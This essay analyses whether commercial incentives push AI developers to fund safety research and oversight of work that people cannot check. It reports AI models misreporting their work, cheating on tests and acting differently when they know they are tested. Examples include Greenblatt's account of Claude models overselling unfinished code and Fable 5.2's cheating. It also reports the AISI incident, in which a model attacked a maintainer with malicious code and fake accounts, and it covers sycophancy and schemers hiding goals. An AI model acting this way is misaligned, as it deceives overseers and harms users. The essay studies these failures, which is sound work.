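Even a company that wants to be careful has to think about its competitors. Askell and colleagues describe a race in which one company cuts its safety spending to release products sooner, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. They may all end up in roughly the positions they started in but with more dangerous systems, though every one of them would have preferred that they all be careful. Jones described the dilemma to Gilson from the point of view of a single company, which reasons that it should stay in the race because the race will continue whether or not it slows down, and it may be safer than the others.

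The argument assumes that companies benefit from being first to market. Askell and colleagues accept that they may not, since late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which value speed too, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

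In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how version 3.0 of the company's safety policy replaced a rule that could have stopped a release with goals that the company publishes and grades itself on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others continue.

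Whether he is right depends on how many customers leave. Suppose two equal firms each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing the $50 trillion catastrophe, and only one adopts the safeguard. Each firm's risk rises or falls in proportion to how much people use its systems. If the safer firm keeps all its customers, society saves $25 billion a year. If a quarter of its business moves to the other firm, society still saves almost $19 billion. The saving disappears only if all of its business moves.

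Caution by one firm can therefore do a lot of good even when some customers leave. But a firm that loses a quarter of its business might lose $125 billion of its value, far more than the $2 billion cost of the safeguard. A pause would probably drive away more customers than a safeguard, so Kaplan's argument is stronger for pauses. Anthropic has another reason to fear falling behind. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

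Nine months later, Anthropic nevertheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and security, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, said no incident had prompted the decision. He could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

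Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that investors weren't alarmed, but it is weak evidence that they reward caution, because rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the same weekend. Part of the delay also served the company directly, since better security makes its models harder to steal.

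The broad commercial incentive may have mattered more. Earlier that month, a coalition had published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public. Even so, Anthropic alone will try out a waiting period of only 14 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, while Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

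In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but he thinks companies can counter it with a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says after a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible in a field where companies compete hard for staff. It should work best for practices recruits can see and understand, and they are less likely to know whether a company has done enough to rule out a failure that has never happened.

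### The state laws

Legislators can act on all four problems, and three American states have begun to. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main duties of large frontier developers, those that build the most capable models.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
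| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws do little to make a developer bear the cost of a catastrophe. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or one two-thousandth of the yearly cost of the hypothetical safeguard. The laws will probably do more to address missing information. Incident reports could reveal patterns in precursors that no single company would recognise, although they can only include incidents that someone notices. A published framework might help a court decide whether a developer was negligent. Independent audits could give insurers some of the evidence they need to charge careful firms less.

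The laws also help with competition, because a large developer that obeys them knows its large rivals must too. California and New York apply their rules to companies with annual revenue of at least about $500 million, according to Lawfare, which adds that startups dispute whether this threshold spares them the cost of compliance. In Shavell's model, the firms with the fewest assets take the least care. In the invented example, a startup worth $1 billion would save only $500,000 a year in expectation by halving the risk. Exempting small companies therefore makes sense only as long as they can't build the most dangerous models.

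In his essay, Amodei calls for binding federal rules that go further, including mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how quickly AI can improve AI. A company that wants to be careful but fears its competitors would ask for such rules, and so might a market leader that thought it could bear the costs more easily than its rivals. We can't tell from the request alone which motive matters more.

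### Misuse and hidden goals

Companies already spend money on preventing some catastrophes, especially those that would begin with someone misusing a model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The company accepted a commercial cost, since customers who get worse answers have a reason to leave. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that delaying or restricting a model for safety could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

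The company has also paid to find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February, to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic compared the two on its biological weapons safeguards and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company announced in September that it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons.

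Misuse gets this attention partly because companies can measure its precursors even when no catastrophe has occurred. People keep trying to get around the safeguards, so a company can count the attempts and see how many succeed. It can also run a bug bounty to get more attempts on demand. The public understands the danger easily, so neglecting it damages a company's reputation. Premise 4 is therefore wrong if it means that developers won't spend on preventing misuse, though they may still spend much less than the $25 billion calculation would justify.

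A model with hidden misaligned goals presents a different problem because the developer is testing the same system that causes the harm. If the model's behaviour improves after training, it may have become safer or just better at avoiding detection. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares this with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while his rivals failed drug tests, until investigators discovered his doping years later.

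In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a possible precursor while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute reports that it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This didn't make attacks less frequent, although when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

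Anthropic responded with its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The narrow commercial incentive alone doesn't easily explain why the company reacted publicly to an alarming failure that had not harmed its customers. But a government body had found the failure, and customers might not have, since the usual safeguards were off during the test. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to trust.

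Developers do have a narrow incentive to catch some hidden goals, because they will want to find any model that sabotages their products. Anthropic's models write a large share of its code and do some of its safety research, and its prospectus warns that misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. The prospectus also says that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure alignment may decline.

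Premise 4 is strongest for a model that does excellent work until it has a chance to seize power. Until then, customers and the company's engineers have nothing to complain about. Insurers can't set a premium that reflects the danger, and an auditor can confirm only that the model passed the available tests. Some of the staff Anthropic moved in 2026 may be working on this problem, though others went to security, monitoring and safeguards.

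## Why products may not pay for oversight beyond human judgement

A model that hides its goals escapes commercial pressure because nobody sees anything to complain about. Ordinary mistakes can escape it in the same way. If a model writes a legal opinion with an error that no lawyer would find, the client pays and comes back with more work. The main argument against leaving the training signal to developers starts from mistakes like this:

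1. Buyers pay for quality that they can recognise.
2. A product therefore has to satisfy only the people who evaluate it.
3. Accuracy beyond those people's judgement earns the developer nothing.
4. Research on overseeing work that people can't judge is therefore as poorly rewarded as catastrophe avoidance.

According to this argument, developers spend heavily on feedback, but that spending does not cover the tasks where a very capable system would most need supervision.

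The evaluators in this argument have to include people other than customers. Few patients can tell whether medical advice is right, but developers pay doctors to grade it because doctors use the models too and a dangerous answer can end up in the news. So the argument applies only to errors that the best experts a developer can hire would miss.

### Credence goods

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. Earlier work had distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge after opening the bottle.

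Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, note that economists use the term "credence good" in two ways. In the first, the buyer can see whether the problem has gone away but not whether the remedy was the right one. A driver whose car runs again doesn't know whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. In the second, the buyer never learns the quality, as with tuna that may or may not come from a dolphin-friendly fishery. A legal opinion with an undetectable error is closer to the second kind.

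Sellers seem to exploit buyers' ignorance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family was. Sellers can also do too little, which economists call undertreatment. This is closer to a model giving a quick, plausible answer to a question that needed a careful one.

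A simplified version of Dulleck and colleagues' model, with invented figures, shows the cost of undertreatment. Half of all customers need a thorough job, which costs the seller $60, and the other half need only a quick one, which costs $20. A job that solves the problem is worth $100 to the customer, and one that doesn't is worth nothing. If every customer gets the right job, the average cost is $40, so the average gain to buyer and seller together is $100 − $40 = $60. But a seller who can charge the same price for either job will always do the quick one. That solves the problem only half the time, so the average gain falls to $50 − $20 = $30.

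Dulleck and colleagues tested four possible remedies on 936 people, who played buyers and sellers in 16 versions of such a market. In theory, it should be enough either to make sellers provide a job that solves the problem (liability) or to let buyers see which job they got (verifiability). In the experiment, liability made a large difference, but verifiability made little or none. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before also had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability, sellers still often did too little.

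Competition between AI developers might therefore make advice cheaper without making it sounder. The experiment may even overstate how well liability works, because its organisers always knew which job each buyer needed. A court can't enforce a duty to give sound advice if nobody can tell whether the advice was sound. Enforcement is already imperfect in ordinary markets for expert services, according to *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), which studies how language models might change those markets.

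AI also differs from car repair in what the seller knows. A mechanic can diagnose the fault and then choose whether to cheat. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* describes the language model as an expert that the consumer can't adequately evaluate. On the hardest tasks, its developer may be no better able to evaluate it. An honest developer would then sell the same flawed advice as a dishonest one. Preventing fraud wouldn't help much, but research into telling good answers from bad ones might.

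### Two strategy reports

Suppose a company asks two AI models to report on whether it should enter a new market. Both reports are clear and well sourced, and the directors, who know their industry, rate them equally. Only one is sound, because the other assumes that customers in the new market behave like the company's existing ones. The evidence against this assumption is a pattern across thousands of documents that no director will read.

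Suppose a developer sells 10,000 such reports a year for $20,000 each, and 60% of them are sound. A sound report is worth $100,000 to the client and an unsound one is worth nothing. Better oversight during training would raise the sound share to 90% and cost $30 million a year. Clients would get 3,000 more sound reports, worth $300 million, or ten times what the oversight costs. But if clients can't tell sound reports from unsound ones, they won't pay more, and the developer loses $30 million a year.

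The developer gains only from preventing flaws that clients would otherwise discover. If clients discover 10% of unsound reports and demand their money back, better oversight prevents 300 refunds a year, saving $6 million. It pays for itself only if clients would discover at least half of the unsound reports. Better oversight could also lose the developer some sales if clients prefer confident reports and sound reports tend to admit more doubt.

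A rival could try to profit from the flaws by selling a model that criticises strategy reports. If the directors can confirm a flaw once the critic has pointed it out, they can start to recognise quality, and the developer has a reason to improve. If they can't, they have no way to choose between the report and the criticism.

### Christiano's exchange with Critch

Christiano made a similar argument in 2021, in reply to a post by Critch that imagined automated companies gradually slipping out of human control. Critch thought that trillion-dollar technology companies would always try to make their systems do what the companies wanted, so a newcomer worried about human extinction would do more good by studying how many people and institutions can share control of AI. He didn't want Christiano to change fields, since the companies would still need people to work on alignment.

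Christiano answered that in Critch's story the companies try to align their systems and fail. He thought that for many uses, people would be reasonably satisfied with the misaligned systems in that story, which appear to do a good job, keep the board happy and pass the best audits that people can understand. Commercial incentives might therefore not push companies to reach a safe level of alignment.

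He also argued that few people were working on these problems at the time, so each new researcher made a large proportional difference. If a lot of money was going to arrive later, people who trained early would be especially valuable, because a field is hard to expand quickly. He added that AI might advance too fast for anyone to solve the problems just in time. These reasons weaken as companies hire more alignment researchers, but his point about boards and audits does not, because a company could spend a great deal on alignment and still aim only at approval.

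The commercial incentive for this oversight depends on what the board can see. If the system's bad decisions eventually reduce profits, the directors will find out, though perhaps too late. They are much less likely to notice harm that never shows up in the accounts, or a system that serves them well while it gains control over the information they receive.

### Would developers make it a top priority?

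Buyers may be easy to please, but developers want to build models that surpass people, and they need some way to train them. For this reason, a commenter on *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, a post by the AI researcher David Krueger, predicted that companies will make superhuman supervision a top priority once it becomes tractable. The commenter also complained that safety teams with a lot of computing power were mostly working on this already, when they could have chosen research with fewer side effects.

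This objection is serious, partly because developers are among the heaviest users of their own models. In the example, a developer that used all 10,000 reports itself would gain the full $300 million from better oversight. A company that relies on AI to design its next model suffers from design errors even if no reviewer notices them, so it would want to pay for accuracy that no customer could recognise.

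Even a company that wants accuracy has to know which oversight method provides it. It can test research that makes models more capable by training a model on the new design and measuring the result, but there may be no comparable test for an argument that a model is safe to release. Without one, the company is in the same position as the directors with their two reports, even though it would bear part of the loss.

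If Krueger is right that a particular project in superhuman supervision is mostly capabilities research, companies probably have a reason to fund it. A critic therefore can't consistently call a project capabilities research and also say that no company would want it. Each criticism could still be true of a different project, since a method that helps models write better code may not help with judging safety arguments.

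Krueger's main worry is that relying on AI assistants to judge safety is circular. If people judge a system safe with an assistant's help, their judgement is only as good as the assistant, and nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant to start from. He does see a use for AI help as a second filter, where developers release a system only if both unaided people and people with AI help judge it safe. If unaided people miss 20% of unsafe systems and assisted people miss 10%, the two filters together miss only 2%, provided their mistakes are independent. If every system that fools the assisted group also fools the unaided one, the two filters together still miss 10%.

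Christiano replied that clever systems are dangerous whatever job people give them. He added that if developers keep building larger models but avoid training them to act, anyone who later fine-tunes one could cause a catastrophe. He thought making models of a fixed size more useful might well reduce the risk of a model that only pretends to be aligned, because he saw training bigger models as by far the larger risk. He also thought that if dangerously clever systems arrived, people would probably want aligned ones doing complicated work on their side.

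Krueger saw no conflict between asking developers not to build bigger models and asking them not to train models for complicated tasks, since a society worried enough to do one would probably do the other. He also thought that AI agents might not appear for a long time without reinforcement learning or similar methods. Another participant doubted this, because someone could turn even a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Developers now spend heavily on environments that train models to act, so the restraint Krueger hoped for has not happened. His circularity problem remains, so companies may not know when their supervision has worked.

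### Three classes of task

The argument about buyers depends on what can reveal an error, and how soon.

| Who or what can check the work | Examples | Do products reward accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| People | A short piece of code, a description of a picture | Yes |
| A proof checker, experiment or later outcome | A formal proof, a game of Go, a forecast | Yes, even beyond human judgement |
| Nothing, in the time available | Whether a plan for aligning advanced AI is sound | Only the appearance of it |

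With AI help, people can check a wider range of work. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes a model that writes an entire codebase with subtle bugs. People are bad at finding such bugs, but if a second model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, a programmer can confirm the bug fairly easily. Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, hoped to repeat this process through recursive reward modelling, in which each assistant helps people judge the harder tasks used to train the next one.

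Developers have a commercial reason to do at least the early rounds. Customers want code that works, and an assistant that finds bugs saves expensive expert time. In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike said that developers can currently pay people to answer questions such as whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long task, but that this will eventually stop working. Later rounds are riskier because nobody may know which tasks the assistant can be trusted on. Leike worried that a model might understand this better than its trainers and cheat on exactly the tasks they couldn't check.

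Accuracy beyond human judgement can earn money when something other than a person can check the work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days in 2026 to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so nobody has to read the whole proof to know that it is correct. People still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians mean by it, but that is a far smaller job.

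A checker like this can also supply a training signal. The developer can reward a model for each proof the checker accepts, with no human rating. Much earlier, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned only from wins and losses, and probably made moves that top players couldn't reliably recognise as good.

Most automatic checks are weaker than a proof checker. A model can pass software tests by exploiting gaps in them, and an experiment can measure the wrong thing. Even so, AI may improve fastest at work that machines can check. That includes much of the work of making AI more capable, but less of the work of making it safe.

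So the argument about buyers holds at most for tasks whose results can't be checked soon. Experts can disagree for years about whether an approach to alignment is promising, or whether an interpretability result means what its discoverers think, with nothing to settle the question in the meantime. Leike gave economic policy as an example from outside AI, and wasn't sure that anyone has a good way of telling which policies are good. Developers can sell models that sound wise about such questions. The models might also have some real accuracy, if what they learn from checkable work carries over, but developers couldn't rely on customer complaints to find out when it hadn't.

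### Later outcomes as training data

Some work becomes easier to check with time. Nobody can grade a strategy report properly on the day it arrives, but six months later some of its predictions will have come true or failed. Developers already get a little of this information when users come back with complaints. They could get much more by using the model to survey users after six weeks about how its advice worked out.

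Outcomes are noisy because good plans sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes succeed. Suppose sound strategies succeed 60% of the time and unsound ones 40%. If 60% of a model's reports are sound, a client's success raises the chance that the report behind it was sound from 60% to only 69%. A developer with thousands of clients can still compare models by their clients' success rates. Clients would succeed 52% of the time with a model whose reports are 60% sound, and 58% of the time if 90% were sound. About 1,100 outcomes per model would usually be enough to detect the difference.

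The developer could then advertise the better results, so buyers would pay for soundness they can't see in any single report. This would give many strategy reports a timely check. This approach works less well for decisions that are rare or unlike one another, since there may never be 1,100 comparable outcomes.

Slow feedback also gives mistakes more time to accumulate. In the earlier example of the low-stakes bound, with a delay of 30 decisions before retraining, the permitted loss per decision fell to 0.03 after a million decisions. At 10,000 reports a year, a six-month wait is a delay of 5,000 decisions, and reaching the same loss takes about 28 billion decisions. This is a worst-case bound, and real systems may learn much faster.

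A developer could shorten the wait by training a second model to forecast outcomes from past reports, then rewarding new reports that it predicts will succeed. Prediction markets and investors similarly pay for an idea before anyone knows whether it works. But the second model is a reward model like any other, and the model being trained might learn to score well on it without giving better advice.

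Waiting to see what happens is no use for some safety questions, such as whether a model would seize power given a real chance. The outcome that would settle that question is the catastrophe itself.

### How to study oversight beyond the evaluator

Methods for overseeing work that nobody can judge are hard to test directly, because nobody can check the results. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, suggested using tasks at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. Researchers look for a way to help the less capable group judge the model's work as well as the experts would. Cotra called this "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

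For example, English speakers who know little or no French might train a model to translate between the two languages. They could use a dictionary, split the work among many people or ask other models to explain difficult phrases. People fluent in both languages could then judge the result. Cotra later agreed that the training should not use any data from these experts, because otherwise the method might succeed only by relying on their knowledge.

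A company that only wanted a good translator would hire bilingual people. Cotra made this point herself in answering the objection that her proposal sounded like profit-seeking. Researchers who use sandwiching deliberately make the job harder than a business needs it to be, and they look for general methods where a business would accept a shortcut that suits one product. Cotra thought that going beyond human feedback had less commercial support than work on human feedback itself.

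Cotra guessed in 2021 that at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year went to work with human demonstrations and feedback. OpenAI alone planned to spend more than that in 2025, so her figure is badly out of date. Her prediction about how developers would spend the money has held up fairly well, since they have mostly paid for better evaluators. They have much less reason to learn to work without evaluators until even the best ones are no longer good enough.

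Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simple form of sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and questions about long passages that they had little time to read. They could chat with a language model that was often wrong. With its help they did substantially better than they did alone. They also did better than the model alone, so they weren't merely copying its answers. The experiment showed that people can get useful help from an unreliable assistant, but it didn't test an assistant that was trying to mislead them.

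Sandwiching works only where trustworthy experts exist. Leike recommended another test, which starts with a real question and a model's answer. A person or another model adds a subtle flaw to a copy of the answer. Evaluators see either the original or the flawed copy, at random, and some get AI help. Because the flaw is deliberate, the researchers know where it is and can measure whether the help makes evaluators more likely to find it.

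In a study by Leike's team, critiques written by a model helped people find more flaws in summaries, whether the summaries were written by people, written by AI or deliberately altered by people to include mistakes. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a test with planted flaws covers only those that somebody thought of planting. A member of Leike's audience also pointed out that an assistant might recognise the traces of an edit without understanding what is wrong.

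OpenAI's 2023 paper *Weak to strong generalization* trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which made many mistakes. With a method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks, far better than its supervisor. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is discouraging because reward models have to make these predictions.

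One reader asked how training GPT-4 on GPT-2's labels counted as alignment research, given that it seemed to measure only capabilities. It counts because the labels are restricted to those a weaker supervisor can provide. A company that wanted the best possible GPT-4 would use accurate labels and have no commercial reason to use GPT-2's. The method becomes valuable for products only when people are the weak supervisors and no better labels exist.

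Debate experiments give the weaker judge more information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue about questions on a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The debaters could quote the story, so much of the gain may have come from the judges learning what was in it, the limitation Buhl and colleagues noted.

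Alignment research itself may be the task that matters most here. Leike wanted to train AI to do it, and argued that it must be easier to evaluate than to produce, since otherwise human researchers would struggle to recognise one another's good ideas. Some alignment research clearly is easier to evaluate. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude, working autonomously, trained models to do better on public benchmarks for all 10 categories of alignment failure it worked on, without making the models less capable. Anyone can rerun the benchmarks to confirm the scores without understanding how Claude achieved them. It is much harder to check whether a better score means that the underlying fault has gone, and a company that needs only a good score to release its product has little commercial reason to find out.

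## Whether feedback work done for products also serves safety

Premise 3 of the argument for leaving the training signal to developers is that the research they pay for is the research that safety needs. This could be false because product research aims for answers that people approve of, rather than the correct answers that safety needs. It could also be false if a company cares a great deal about correctness but develops methods that don't transfer beyond its own kinds of task.

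### Approval and correctness

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users'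 response. None of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

The ratings were probably an accurate record of what users liked. A reward model that predicted them better would have made the problem worse, so more research of the same kind could not have fixed it.

Controlled studies suggest that the episode had a systematic cause. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 15,000 human comparisons of the sort that developers use to train reward models. An answer's agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it. Other things being equal, people also tended to prefer truthful answers, so training on these comparisons would reward a model both for agreeing with the user and for being truthful, and these conflict when the user is wrong.

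*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got sycophantic advice about a conflict with someone became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that tracked only satisfaction and repeat use would conclude that the sycophantic model was the better product.

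*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most worrying result about the training signal. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passage questions and 18 on the programming problems.

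The time limit probably explains part of this, since people given an afternoon would catch more mistakes. But developers pay evaluators by the hour, and models now produce work that would take more than an afternoon to check.

### Faults that customers notice

Companies have a commercial reason to fix such faults once they become visible, because visible faults lose them customers. OpenAI acted within days, without a regulator having to ask, and said afterwards that it would block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour even if its metrics looked good. But it acted so quickly in large part because the fault was ridiculous. Users were posting screenshots of the model praising terrible ideas, and they would have had nothing to post if it had only agreed with them slightly too often.

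A developer's fix may also be narrower than it appears. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in environments that tempt a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought that even the 10% might be grading errors, because Fable 5.2's explanations sounded so honest. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had claimed its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and that the difference mattered.

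Fable 5.2 exploited weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, and it seemed to overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. The large improvement was limited to cheating that is easy to distinguish from honest work. In one environment, adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same sentence reduced its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%.

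This work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The pattern is what one would expect if a developer had trained away the cheating that its tests could detect, but a more capable model might also be better at recognising a test. Either way, a customer who relied on the headline rate would overestimate how much had changed.

### Overselling on tasks that are hard to check

The same fault appears when AI companies and researchers use models for their own work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt described using mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often leaving them to work for long periods on difficult projects. He reported that they oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished, especially on large tasks and on tasks that a program couldn't easily check. He thought that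 models were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it.

For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that a user could interrupt it partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, the model answered that it hadn't.

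Using a second model as a reviewer helped, but only up to a point. On one project, several agents had worked separately to improve a score, and Greenblatt asked another agent to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was blatant cheating, but the merging agent's summary did not flag it. The agent said so as soon as he asked, but by then he had wasted time tuning the combined result. Reviewers did better when he told them which kind of cheating to look for, which requires a person to suspect it already.

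Greenblatt's best guess at the cause is the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. If a grader is more likely to notice a failed attempt than a missing one, a model gets more reward by skipping the difficult part without saying so. This is much the same mechanism as in the sycophancy studies, with a grader in place of the flattered user.

These are one person's impressions, and he deliberately used the models near the limit of their abilities, where he expects the problem to be worst. He often couldn't tell whether a model was misbehaving or just not good enough. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding agent oversold its work less but was also less competent on vaguely specified tasks. Still, developers' own tests have found related behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45% of the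 time by default, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed one in 29% of samples.

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He put the chance that it would be virtually eliminated at about 45%. Both forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for the models of 2027 as his were for the models of 2026, so a company can't fulfil them by improving only on the 2026 tasks.

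But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where products reward only the appearance of accuracy. Checking such work may be nearly as hard as doing it. He also noticed that the models barely seemed to try on conceptual work and writing. Nobody had caught them clearly cheating there, which makes it harder for a developer to know what to train against.

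### How companies might fix it for themselves

A company that wants AI to do its research has a strong reason to stop models from overselling bad work. The benefit to safety depends on how the company does this. Greenblatt describes four possible ways, considering little more than the narrow commercial incentive.

| What companies do | Effect on safety research |
|---|---|
| Collect good data and labels for the parts of capabilities research that are fairly easy to check | Helps with safety work that resembles ordinary machine learning, perhaps not with the rest |
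| Organise research around easily measured targets and train models to be extremely good at hitting them | No help with harder-to-check work |
| Develop something like scalable oversight for tasks on which experts mostly agree | Helps with some safety work, but falls far short of what would justify leaving the work to AI |
| Find general methods that make good behaviour on checkable tasks carry over to others | Mostly or fully solves the problem, unless models are scheming |

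A scheming model, meaning one that secretly pursues its own aims, might behave well on certain tasks because people can check them. A method that relies on this good behaviour carrying over to tasks people can't check would therefore give little protection against scheming by default.

The routes lead to very different estimates of how neglected the remaining work is. In the invented example given earlier, $50m went directly to training signals for hard-to-check tasks and $1,950m to other training-signal research. An extra $1m was worth 0.04 in catastrophe avoidance. If easily measured targets are enough for companies, none of the $1,950m carries over, and an extra $1m for hard-to-check tasks is worth 0.12. If companies find general methods and half of the $1,950m carries over, the extra $1m is worth about 0.006.

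If these two outcomes are equally likely, the average of 0.12 and 0.006 is 0.063, which puts hard-to-check tasks ahead of catastrophe avoidance. Assuming instead that a quarter carries over would give 0.011 and wrongly put catastrophe avoidance well ahead. Work on hard-to-check tasks is worth so much more if product research fails to transfer that a funder can think transfer quite likely and still have a good reason to pay for that work.

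Some commercial fixes could also improve products while making them more dangerous. For example, companies could train their models on customers' real projects, which would reduce the sloppiness that customers complain about. The rewards would then depend on the real-world outcomes of long projects. Greenblatt worries that models could learn to pursue apparent success over longer periods, and to tamper with whatever people later use to measure it.

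Overall, he thinks commercial incentives may help a lot but won't solve the problem. His reason is that safety will eventually need AI that does confusing conceptual work well without supervision, and companies have no strong reason to reach that standard. He isn't sure about this, and thinks companies might also fail to fix faults that are costing them money.

### The case for transfer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives the best reasons for optimism. Anyone who wants to automate difficult work will have trouble evaluating it. Models already cheat on the programming tasks that make up much of capabilities research. If a company asks a model for a plan to build more advanced AI, and the model tailors the plan to the company's mistaken ideas, the plan will fail. Product designers and cancer researchers would have similar trouble. We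 should therefore expect companies to spend heavily on solving the problem, and until they solve it, it should slow down capabilities research too.

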